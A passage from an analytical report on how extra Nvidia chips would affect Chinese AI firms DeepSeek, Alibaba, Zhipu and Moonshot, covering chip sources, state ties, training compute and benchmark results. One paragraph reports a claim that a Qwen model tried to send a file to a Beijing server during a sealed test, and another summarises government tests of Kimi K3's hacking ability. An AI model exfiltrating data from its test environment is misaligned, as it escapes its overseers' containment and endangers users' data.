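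So far the closer ties have coincided mainly with a change in industrial compliance, through DeepSeek's turn toward Ascend. State shareholders cannot have caused its chatbots to give official answers on sensitive subjects, or Chinese army units to seek systems built on its models, because both were already happening when Liang was still turning investors away.

The choice of chips for V5 should help to distinguish between the explanations. If DeepSeek pre-trains V5 on Ascends because it cannot get enough Nvidia chips, then a larger supply of H200s would probably bring it back to Nvidia. If it has plenty of H200s and uses Ascends anyway, even though training is slower or the model is worse, official pressure would become the more likely reason.

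## Alibaba: a large cloud company with several sources of chips

Like DeepSeek, Alibaba is based in Hangzhou, but it is far larger and more varied. It started in online shopping and now runs China's biggest cloud service, which rents computers and software to other organisations. It also designs AI chips and develops the Qwen family of language models. Alibaba's researchers share its chips with many paying customers, including public bodies, while DeepSeek uses its chips for research and for serving its own models. The same shipment of chips could therefore have quite different effects at the two firms.

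### Where Alibaba gets its chips

Alibaba does not publish a count of its accelerators. They come from at least four sources, and the evidence for each is uneven:

- Nvidia chips from before the rules tightened. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year, and $4 billion worth of chips for 2024. The A800 was an older relative of the H800, and the American rule of October 2023 stopped sales of both. The newspaper gave one total for all four firms, so Alibaba's share is anyone's guess.
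- H20s. The Information reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered at least $16 billion worth in the first three months of 2025. Nvidia booked only $4.6 billion of H20 sales that quarter before Washington began to require a licence, so many of these chips probably never arrived.
- Data centres abroad. In November 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed people, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in South-East Asia. They leased Nvidia chips there from non-Chinese operators, which American rules then allowed.
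- T-Head, the chip design company that Alibaba set up in 2018 and still owns.

Of Alibaba's chip sources, T-Head has changed most. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in March 2026 that T-Head had delivered more than 470,000 chips and that its annual revenue was running above 10 billion yuan, according to *消息称阿里平头哥计划明年赴港IPO* (杨, 2026). That is an impressive number of chips, but they were probably not very powerful. In September 2025 the state broadcaster CCTV showed a data centre of the telecoms operator China Unicom with 16,384 T-Head chips and a combined speed of 1,945 petaFLOPS (1,945,000 TFLOPS), or about 119 TFLOPS per chip. If the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, as it usually is, the H20 is about a quarter faster, at 148 TFLOPS, and the H100 is about eight times as fast, at 989.

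If all 470,000 chips were of this kind, they could do about as much arithmetic as 56,000 H100s. The true figure could be lower, because T-Head also makes server processors and other chips, or higher if the later accelerators were faster. Alibaba does not keep all of this capacity for itself. By June more than 650 businesses had used Zhenwu, T-Head's line of data-centre accelerators, and outside customers made up more than 60% of the total. 杨 does not say whether the total refers to customers or chips.

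Alibaba seems to have used T-Head chips first for inference and for training small models. On 19 November 2026, Wu told investors that T-Head chips were training the next Qwen model, according to TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026). This is probably true in some sense, but "training" covers everything from the main run to late fine-tuning, so Nvidia chips could still be doing most of the computation. Wu also had a reason to promote the chips. Nine days earlier, Alibaba had announced that T-Head had filed for a share listing in Hong Kong, as Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s Chipmaking Arm T-Head Files for Spin-Off Listing in Hong Kong* reports. 杨 puts the fundraising target at $2 billion to $3 billion.

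The evidence that Alibaba is serious about its chip unit, T-Head, is stronger than the evidence that T-Head's chips can already replace Nvidia's. Alibaba tripled T-Head's capital in June, the unit's first injection in over three years, according to *Alibaba chip unit T-Head triples capital amid AI hardware bet* (Cao, 2026) in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that the Zhenwu M890 is due to launch fully this year and that two successors, the V900 and J900, are due to enter mass production in 2027.

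However, T-Head only designs chips. To make them, it needs Chinese factories and fast memory, which Huawei also needs. Making more T-Head chips may therefore somewhat reduce the number of Ascend chips Huawei can make, whereas importing H200s uses no Chinese factory capacity.

### Spending and demand

In February 2025 Alibaba said it would invest at least 380 billion yuan, then about $53 billion, in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent on them in the previous ten. By November 2025 Wu was telling investors that Alibaba could not install servers fast enough to keep up with customers' orders, and that 380 billion yuan might be too little. *Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports a longer-term goal of 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032.

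Alibaba has an incentive to tell shareholders that demand exceeds supply, because its spending plan averages about 32 billion yuan a quarter, while Global Times puts its revenue from AI products at 17.92 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026. But that revenue had at least doubled year on year for 13 consecutive quarters. Wu also said in November 2026 that new capacity in 2027 and 2028 would make the pace of model development "more controllable", which suggests that a lack of capacity is slowing it now.

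*Aegaeon* (2025), a paper by researchers from Peking University and Alibaba Cloud, describes chip use in Alibaba's marketplace for AI models. The marketplace offers a great many models, most of which customers rarely use, and 17.7% of the chips were handling only 1.35% of the requests. The researchers built a system that lets several models share a chip by switching between them before they finish their answers. In a trial of more than three months, it cut the number of H20s needed for dozens of models from 1,192 to 213. DeepSeek needs such a system much less because it serves only a handful of models, all of them busy.

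In January 2026, Lin Junyang, then Qwen's technical lead, described the same problem from the researchers' side. Lin said OpenAI could devote a huge amount of compute to next-generation research, while meeting delivery demands took up most of Alibaba's compute. Lin had an interest in getting more chips for Qwen, but Lin's account fits what Wu has told investors.

### The Qwen models

Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025 as a set of eight open-weight models. The smallest has 0.6 billion parameters and can run on a phone, while the largest has 235 billion, of which 22 billion are active. Alibaba reported training them on 36 trillion tokens.

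By the rule of thumb for training cost, the largest model took about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly one and a half times as much as DeepSeek's V3. Six of the others are "dense", meaning that every parameter works on every token. The biggest dense model has 32 billion parameters, so it took about 6.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the flagship did. The eight models have about 85 billion active parameters between them. If each saw all 36 trillion tokens, the whole set took

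$$6 \times 85 \text{ billion} \times 36 \text{ trillion} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP}$$

or almost four times as much as the flagship alone. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s would have needed about ten months for this at the speed of the V3 run. Alibaba economised on the later stages by training the small models on the outputs of the large ones, which it says took a tenth of the chip time of its full post-training process.

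The current flagship is Qwen4-Max, a mixture-of-experts model with 2.4 trillion parameters that can take in a million tokens of text, images and video. Alibaba released it on 16 November 2026 with closed weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships, though Alibaba had kept at least one of them, Qwen3-Max, closed in 2025. Сизов reports that Alibaba will soon publish smaller versions of the new model, and that Qwen is the world's most downloaded open-weight family.

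Qwen4-Max is less than three weeks old, and there seems to be no independent evaluation of it comparable to CAISI's test of DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Alibaba's own scores are mixed. It says the model beats Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding benchmarks. But the charts it published, as Stan describes them, look less flattering:

| Benchmark | Qwen4-Max | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 |
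|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (coding) | 75.7 | 74.2 | not given |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line tasks) | 48.5 | 59.6 | 67.2 |

A lead of 1.5 points on DeepSWE is too small to mean much. Qwen4-Max's deficit of almost 19 points to Kimi on Terminal-Bench is harder to dismiss, particularly as a developer normally has no reason to make its own model look worse. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, is a much smaller company, and Alibaba owns a stake in it. One benchmark isn't enough to show which model is better overall, but Alibaba's larger supply of chips has not put it ahead of its Chinese rivals on every measure.

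### Compute or cloud sales?

Alibaba needed a lot of chips to train so many models, but having them does not explain why it used them this way. It spent more compute on a 32-billion-parameter dense model than on its flagship, which a laboratory that only wanted the best possible model would be unlikely to do.

The cloud business is the more likely reason. Some customers need a small, cheap model to sort millions of product reviews, while others need a big one to run an agent that writes software. Open weights make it easy for developers to start with Qwen, and some will later rent Alibaba's servers to run it. Alibaba sells the largest model only through its own services. It offered a limited preview of Qwen4-Max on 11 November and opened it to everyone through QwenCloud five days later, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window*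 (2026). Stan gives the price as $1.50 per million tokens read and $4.50 per million written.

Alibaba may have had other reasons for keeping Qwen4-Max closed. Сизов links the model's new safeguards to a series of incidents that raised fears about hacking with open-weight models, and Alibaba says it removed training data that would have improved the model's attack skills. China's draft rule on sharing frontier models abroad may also have made Alibaba cautious. These concerns and the desire to sell access all favor a closed model, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

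A chip shortage gives a cloud company an added reason to make its models efficient. Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cut the average cost per task on Work360, an internal test of office tasks, to $1.67, from $4.43 for the earlier Qwen3.8-Max. Lower prices may explain part of the drop, but Alibaba also says the model needs fewer tokens for the same work. Alibaba cannot install servers fast enough, and using fewer tokens lets it do more work with the servers it has. DeepSeek has also worked on efficiency, but Alibaba can immediately sell the capacity it frees up.

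Distillation makes it harder to say how much of Qwen's ability comes from Alibaba's own compute. Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the US government accused both firms of drawing on American models "at an industrial scale" since at least 2024. Because the accusation covers both Alibaba and DeepSeek, it does little to explain the differences between them.

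### Ties with good evidence

The Chinese state has publicly shown that it can hurt Alibaba. In October 2020 Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma criticised China's financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks the regulators had stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, which would have been the largest in history. In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, or 4% of its 2019 domestic sales, for pressing merchants not to sell on rival sites. Alibaba accepted the penalty and spent three years under supervision, which the regulator declared complete in August 2024. By February 2025 Ma was back in favour and attended the same meeting with Xi Jinping as DeepSeek's founder.

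The crackdown is good evidence that officials have leverage over Alibaba. Its managers know how officials can punish defiance, and would probably think hard before refusing a request. But the crackdown is rather poor evidence that Alibaba is close to the state, because officials would have had little need to make such an example of the company if it had already been doing everything they wanted.

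The state's known special shareholding in Alibaba is small. In January 2023 the Financial Times reported that a fund belonging to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had taken 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in Guangzhou to tighten control over content on Alibaba's video site Youku and its browser UCWeb. Any influence from the stake would be over videos and news, and nothing suggests that it extends to the cloud division or to Qwen.

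Of Alibaba's ties to the state, its public-sector business probably matters most to what extra chips would do. Since 2016 its City Brain system has analysed traffic-camera footage in Hangzhou and adjusted the city's traffic lights. Officials across Zhejiang province use a government version of DingTalk, its workplace messaging app. China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms operator that the Pentagon had already listed as a Chinese military company, uses T-Head hardware in a data centre.

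In 2020, IPVM, a publication that covers the surveillance industry, found that Alibaba Cloud's website offered face-recognition software that could pick out members of the Uyghur minority. Alibaba said that it was dismayed, that the feature had never left testing, and that it had removed ethnicity from its products. The web page proves that Alibaba's engineers built the feature, but not that any police force used it.

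### The White House memo

The most serious accusation against Alibaba is that it provided technical support for Chinese military "operations" against targets in the United States. This accusation has less public evidence behind it than the others. It comes from a White House memo, reported by the Financial Times in November 2025, about the company's relations with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Trivium China's *White House memo accuses Alibaba of supporting the PLA* (2025) quotes a passage saying that Alibaba gave the government and the PLA access to customer data, including IP addresses, WiFi information and payment records, as well as "different AI-related services".

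The memo included declassified top-secret intelligence, according to Free Malaysia Today's *White House says Alibaba helping Chinese military target US, FT reports* (2025). So the US government may well have evidence it cannot publish. But the Financial Times could not verify the memo's claims, according to AFP's *Alibaba denies report it helps China's military target US* (2025). Alibaba called them "complete nonsense" and described the leak as a malicious attempt to undermine President Trump's trade deal with China.

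Only the phrase about AI services bears on chips, and it is vague. It could mean that Alibaba built a special system for a military unit, or that somebody at a military institute had an ordinary Alibaba Cloud account. More accelerators would help in both cases, but only the first would show that Alibaba had deliberately worked for the PLA.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, argued more generally that Chinese law binds Alibaba wherever it operates, so it must hand over sensitive data when the Party asks or suffer the consequences, as Ma did (*Moolenaar*, 2025). This describes the legal risk reasonably well, but it applies equally to DeepSeek, so it gives no reason to treat Alibaba differently. It also concerns what Alibaba could be made to do, whereas the memo made a claim about what it had already done.

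A separate report about Qwen deserves even more caution. Stan mentions that the AI company Cohere said in October 2026 that the open Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a sealed environment. That is worrying behaviour in an agent, but Cohere competes with Alibaba, and an attempted upload does not by itself show whether anyone wanted the file or who they were.

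### The Pentagon's listing

On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba to its 1260H list of "Chinese military companies". The legal category is broader than its name suggests. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) explains that the category includes firms with direct or indirect affiliations to certain military, security and other government bodies. It also includes contributors to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian technology for defence.

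The Pentagon gave two grounds, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Alibaba Group Holding Limited v. United States Department of Defense*. It said that Alibaba was indirectly affiliated with the commission that supervises state-owned companies, and that its affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology made it a contributor to the defence industry. Tang (2026), in *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD*, reports that the Pentagon named the same ministry in its case against the carmaker BYD and the search company Baidu.

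Neither ground for the listing includes the memo's claims about customer data or AI services for the PLA, so the listing does not corroborate the memo. Affiliation with the industry ministry also does little to distinguish one company from another, because the ministry regulates most of China's technology sector. Alibaba makes this point in its lawsuit: "A regulator is not an affiliate." It also says that it has an independent board, no military licence and no relationship with the state-assets commission (Tang, 2026, *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department*). Alibaba's argument about the ministry seems persuasive on the public evidence, but it leaves open whether the company has military customers.

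The listing does not stop Nvidia from selling Alibaba a licensed chip. It bars the Pentagon from signing contracts with Alibaba from 30 June 2026, and from buying goods or services that include Alibaba's from 30 June 2027, with an exception for components. A larger but more distant threat is a ban on Americans trading Alibaba's shares. WilmerHale notes that the president must report to Congress within two years on whether any listed firm belongs on the Treasury list of companies subject to such a ban. Alibaba's shares trade in New York, so a ban could make it more expensive for the company to raise money for data centres.

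Alibaba challenged its Pentagon listing in court on 23 June 2026 and has so far won only on a side issue. Another US law discourages Pentagon contractors from hiring lobbyists who also work for listed companies, and on 26 October a federal judge temporarily blocked the government from enforcing it in Alibaba's case. Alibaba remains on the list while the main lawsuit continues (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*). Its chances look somewhat better than they did in June, when WilmerHale wrote that the Pentagon had successfully defended its listings. In August an appeals court ordered a review of the drone maker DJI's listing, and another court blocked the listing of the biotechnology firm WuXi AppTec.

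Alibaba denies any military ties and says it builds its products for retail, logistics and business technology, not for defence or intelligence. Its undisputed work for cities and provinces is consistent with that denial. The dispute is about ties to the army and the security services, and the public has seen only an accusation and Alibaba's denial.

### Alibaba and DeepSeek compared

Neither firm is closer to the state across the board:

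| Measure | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Closer to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| State shares | 1% of a media subsidiary | About 5% of the company; the national AI fund has votes | DeepSeek |
| Public contracts | City and provincial systems, chips at China Unicom | State bodies can use its published models without a contract | Alibaba |
| Past punishment | Record fine, three years of supervision | None known | Alibaba |
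| Chips | Own designs at home, leased Nvidia chips abroad | Mostly Nvidia so far, Ascend planned for V5 | Unclear |
| Openness | Smaller models open, Qwen4-Max closed | Main models open | DeepSeek |

The row on chips is hard to interpret because Alibaba profits from doing what the state wants. Beijing wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips, and Alibaba owns a chip company, T-Head, that it is about to sell shares in. Alibaba would have reason to use T-Head's chips even if officials did not care. DeepSeek owns no chipmaker, so its move to Ascend is slightly better evidence of scarcity or official pressure.

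At an assumed $30,000 per chip, another 100,000 H200s would cost each firm $3 billion. That is about a fifth of what DeepSeek raised in its autumn funding round and about a sixth of one year of Alibaba's investment plan.

The chips could have a very large effect on DeepSeek's research. If each chip worked as fast as those in the V3 run, all 100,000 together could repeat V4-Pro's main training in a little over three days. DeepSeek would presumably use them instead to test many more designs and then train a much bigger model. A four-month run on half of the chips would use about 18 times as much compute as V4-Pro did. DeepSeek might not have enough good data or researchers to make full use of the chips, but compute would no longer be the obvious limit. If DeepSeek kept publishing its models, Chinese state bodies would benefit along with everyone else.

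The same chips would make less difference at Alibaba, though they would still matter a lot. On the rough estimate above, they would have nearly twice the arithmetic capacity of all the chips T-Head had delivered by March 2026. Some would go to Qwen, and Alibaba could give it all of them, but given Lin's account, most would probably serve customers who are already waiting, including public bodies. If public bodies took 2% of the new capacity, they would get the equivalent of 2,000 H200s, about as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3.

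So state ties probably do change the effect of extra chips, but mainly through a firm's business with public bodies. DeepSeek's state shareholders would make little difference to whether a police bureau could download its next model. At Alibaba, an existing contract and sales team would make it easier for a public body to use the new capacity.

An American exporter would struggle to prevent this by attaching conditions to the chips. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Beijing had told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips, so some public customers may not want H200s anyway. But Alibaba could move private customers onto H200s and give public customers the T-Head chips this frees up. The American chips would then free capacity for police or military work without any of that work running on them.

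## Zhipu and Moonshot: two start-ups with state money and different chips

Zhipu and Moonshot are more alike than DeepSeek and Alibaba. Both are Beijing start-ups with founders from Tsinghua University, both publish the parameters of their main models, and both have state money. But their legal access to chips differs. Since January 2025, suppliers have needed a special licence to sell Zhipu almost any American technology, while Moonshot has faced only the rules that cover all Chinese firms. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of who owns China's AI companies, notes that Zhipu was the only one of five leading start-ups marked as restricted on a February 2025 roster. Moonshot does not appear to have come under the same restrictions since.

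The comparison between Zhipu and Moonshot is the closest thing to a test of what happens when a strong laboratory loses its legal supply of chips. It is imperfect because Zhipu may still have Nvidia chips and Moonshot may have had some that no Chinese firm can legally buy.

### Zhipu on the Entity List

Researchers from Tsinghua founded Zhipu, which now also calls itself Z.ai, in 2019. In January 2025 BIS put the company on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named firms, saying that its research advanced China's military modernisation. BIS also said it would presume against granting licences to supply the company. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis.

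The listing let Zhipu keep the Nvidia chips it already had. It also may not have stopped Zhipu from renting time on another company's servers, since the list governs the supply of goods. Zhipu has not published an inventory of its chips, so outsiders have to infer what it has from what it says about each model.

Zhipu's clearest claim is that it trained GLM-Image, an image-generating model from January 2026, entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. This is a real result but a small one, since the model has only about 16 billion parameters. Zhipu's description also says that the larger of the model's two parts started from GLM-4-9B, an earlier language model, so the claim does not cover GLM-4-9B's own training.

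### Which chips trained GLM-5?

Zhipu released GLM-5, a much bigger model, in February 2026, and the claim spread that it was trained entirely on Ascend chips. One example is Intelligibberish's blog post *GLM-5* (2026), which says Zhipu used 100,000 Ascend 910Bs, an older chip than the 910C. A post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, also titled *GLM-5*, credits the all-Ascend claim to Reuters. But Reuters reported a company statement that Zhipu had developed the model using domestic chips "for inference", which is at best ambiguous about training.

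Zhipu's own technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), gives the claim little support. Its section on training infrastructure doesn't name any chip, and its section on Chinese chips is about running the finished model. Zhipu's engineers compressed most of the parameters to 4 bits so that the model would fit on a single Huawei server, merged many small operations into larger ones, and adapted the software that handles users' requests. They did similar work for six other Chinese chip makers.

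Two details about GLM-5's reinforcement learning, the stage in which it learned from graded attempts at problems, suggest that at least some of the work ran on Nvidia hardware:

- The engineers had the model write its attempts in 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which the 910B does not support.
- They found that a routine written in Nvidia's CUDA gave slightly inconsistent results and ruined the training within a few steps, so they replaced it. It is hard to see how they would have found this out on Ascends. Some other Chinese chips imitate CUDA, so this isn't proof of Nvidia chips, but it counts against an all-Ascend run.

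The figure of 100,000 chips is also odd, because GLM-5 didn't need that many. The model has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, and Zhipu trained it on 28.5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice as much as DeepSeek's V3. If a 910B does about 320 TFLOPS at 16 bits and runs at 35% of that, 100,000 of them would finish in a week. At an assumed $15,000 each, they would cost $1.5 billion, or 14 times Zhipu's 2025 revenue. A cluster the size of DeepSeek's, with 2,048 H800s, could have trained the model in under four months, and Zhipu could plausibly have had that many Nvidia chips before the listing.

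Zhipu also had a strong incentive to advertise GLM-5 as trained entirely on Ascend chips if it was, as it had done for GLM-Image a month earlier. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) discusses five models trained on local chips, and its tags include GLM-Image but not GLM-5. Zhipu probably did most of GLM-5's training on Nvidia chips, but without the company's records this guess deserves little weight.

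In August 2026, Zhipu itself gave the figure of 100,000, saying that GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, runs entirely on that many Chinese chips, according to *Zhipu AI presenta el GLM-5.3-Flash con 100 000 chips chinos* (2026) on the state-run site China.org.cn. This claim is again about inference. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026) likewise reports that Chinese chips handled all requests during an anonymous public test, in which users consumed more than 60 trillion tokens. If these reports are correct, Zhipu can now serve a popular model at very large scale without Nvidia chips, which is more than DeepSeek could do in April.

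Chip supply also seems to have influenced GLM-5's design. DeepSeek chose V3's number of attention heads, the parts of a model that look back over earlier text, to suit the H800. Zhipu considered that number unsuitable for other hardware. It used a third fewer heads and made each one larger, which kept the amount of training computation the same but reduced the computation needed to generate each token.

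### How good is a laboratory without legal supply?

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, and that its overall ability was similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. That is a lag of about six months, compared with eight for DeepSeek's V4-Pro by the same method. In cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

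James (2026), in *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts*, reports that GLM-5.2 led the open-weight field and was powered by Huawei chips, which could mean training, serving or both. Zhipu placed the model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the best open model for coding, but on PortBench, the private software test, it solved 41.7%, slightly less than V4-Pro and far less than Opus 4.6. On the public SWE-Bench Verified, GLM-5.2 was slightly ahead of V4-Pro. As with DeepSeek, the model looks weaker on a test that its developer could not have seen.

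So the Entity List did not stop Zhipu from competing, and it doesn't seem to have deterred investors much either. Zhipu went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of about $7 billion, and by mid-July it was worth $65 billion.

But this doesn't show that chips matter little. Zhipu may have kept a useful stock of Nvidia chips, and it relied heavily on methods from firms with better access to them. GLM-5 uses DeepSeek's sparse attention, a method for consulting only the most relevant parts of a long text. Zhipu adapted its model to the method with 20 billion tokens of training, whereas DeepSeek had used 944 billion. Without DeepSeek's published work, Zhipu would have had to use its own chips to find out what worked.

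### Moonshot's Kimi models

Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot in 2023. The company was fairly open about its chips at first, disclosing in its July 2025 technical report on Kimi K2 that it used a cluster of H800s. K2 has about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens.

A reasoning version, Kimi K2 Thinking, followed in November 2025. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model yet, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It solved 56.2% of SWE-Bench Verified, against 54.8% for V3.1 and 63.0% for GPT-5. Its clearest gain over V3.1 was on CVE-Bench, one of two cyber tests, where it scored 50.5% against V3.1's 36.7%. The two models tied on the other cyber test.

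Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, was a much larger step. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (吕, 2026) reports that 104 billion of them are active and that Moonshot concedes K3 is slightly weaker overall than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Demand exhausted Moonshot's computing capacity within days, and the company stopped taking new subscribers, according to DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026).

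Moonshot has said much less about the chips used to train K3. 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article from the technology news service of Tencent, which owns part of Moonshot, says the company did not disclose the type or number of chips, or the number of training tokens. The article infers that Moonshot has thousands of Hopper-class chips but no large installation of Blackwell racks. The K3 report mentions testing code on H200s, H20s and another vendor's chips, but those chips were not necessarily used to train the model.

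The White House gave a different account. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s, which are Blackwell chips, and had used more of them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) says Moonshot did not respond to a request for comment. *White House* (Stan, 2026) adds that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) describes the alleged purchases as a breach of both Chinese import controls and American export rules. Kratsios published no evidence with the accusation, and he said only that the chips were "likely" used for training, which is a weaker claim than the headlines make.

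We can't tell from K3's estimated training compute whether it was trained on Hopper or Blackwell chips, because a well-funded start-up could have managed either. If K3 was trained on as many tokens as V4-Pro, 33 trillion, its training took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Five thousand Hopper chips working at the speed of the V3 run would need about four and a half months, and some 30 Blackwell racks could do the same.

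Even with the missing figures, the two firms' growth makes an interesting comparison:

| Model | Release | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 23 trillion | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 104 billion | undisclosed (15.5 to 33 trillion assumed) | 1.0 to 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

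Zhipu's training compute rose by about half between these models, while Moonshot's rose by a factor of three to seven. We would expect this if losing legal chip supply had slowed Zhipu. However, Moonshot had five more months for K3 than Zhipu had for GLM-5, and Zhipu may have wanted a smaller model that Chinese chips could serve cheaply. If Kratsios is right, the comparison also overstates how much legal access helped Moonshot.

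### Kimi K3 in simulated attacks

A week after K3's release, the UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI published a joint test of its hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The test used two exercises. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and scores how far it gets towards a working attack on each. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

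| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | well above K3 |
| Flaws taken as far as running any code | not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | not given | 1 of 10 | up to 7 of 10 |

K3 was clearly ahead of GLM-5.2 but behind the best American models. Its single complete attack is still worrying, because anyone can download K3 and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. K3's lead over GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench is also a little uncertain, because CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% in an assessment two weeks earlier.

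K3's lead did not last long. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 on 14 August and reported a score of 54.4% on ExploitBench, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026). Of the models Zhipu tested, only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A developer's own score deserves some suspicion, but Japan's AI Safety Institute also found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports. Doubling GLM-5.2's score on either official test would put GLM-5.3 well above K3's 32%.

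Zhipu, the firm under tighter restrictions, therefore overtook Moonshot on this one skill in about a month. Zhipu had worked with several Chinese security companies on finding real software flaws, and training a model for that task probably needs far less compute than building a new base model. Once a firm has a good general model, a chip shortage may do little to slow its progress on a particular dangerous ability.

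### State money behind the funds

Moonshot's share register lists no government body among the 13 direct shareholders of its Beijing operating company, and Yang holds 51.8%. But WireScreen found indirect state ownership by calculating "look-through" shares, which trace each shareholder back to its ultimate owners. The calculation multiplies the percentages along each chain of ownership and adds the results. If a city supplies 20% of a fund's money and the fund owns 10% of a start-up, the city's look-through share is 2%.

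By this method, 18 government bodies together hold 18.1% of Moonshot's Beijing company. The national pension fund holds 7.4%, Shenzhen's finance bureau 2.7% and the central commission for state-owned companies 1.3%. The other 15 each hold 1% or less. WireScreen records state enterprises and state-run "guidance funds" separately.

Zhipu's state money is easier to trace than Moonshot's. Its listing prospectus shows government bodies with 4.9% and Tsinghua, a public university, with 3.5%. These figures can't be reliably compared with Moonshot's, which is about twice as high, to judge how close each company is to the state. Zhipu's come from a prospectus and Moonshot's from WireScreen's reconstruction, and both totals may leave out money from state enterprises. Reuters reported in March 2025 that state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu had put about 1.8 billion yuan into Zhipu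 that month, weeks after the United States added the company to its Entity List.

Owning shares is also not the same as having control. A body that puts money into an investment fund usually lets the fund's manager vote the shares, so Shenzhen's finance bureau probably has no say in how Moonshot trains a model. The 18 bodies also answer to different cities, provinces and ministries, and Yang would outvote them even if they all voted together. At Zhipu, eight shareholders who act together hold 30.2%. The state's stake in DeepSeek, by contrast, is tiny but reportedly carries votes.

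Moonshot's ownership is also hard to establish from the Chinese register, which covers the operating company, because foreign venture investors typically hold shares in a parent company abroad. Contracts between the two companies often determine who receives the profits and who has control, and outsiders cannot read them. Press reports of Alibaba's stake in Moonshot, for example, range from the mid-teens to 36%.

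State ownership is a poor predictor of which chips the two firms used. Moonshot has the larger traced state share, yet it built K2 on Nvidia chips and has been accused of evading Beijing's import controls to get more. Zhipu has done more to move to Chinese chips, and its place on the US Entity List gives it an obvious reason to. The Entity List therefore seems to affect industrial compliance, at least, more than state shareholders do.

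### Could distillation explain the small gap?

Chinese firms might stay close to the frontier with fewer chips by learning from American models. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another start-up, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, including 3.4 million by Moonshot. In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build K3, and of using an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection.

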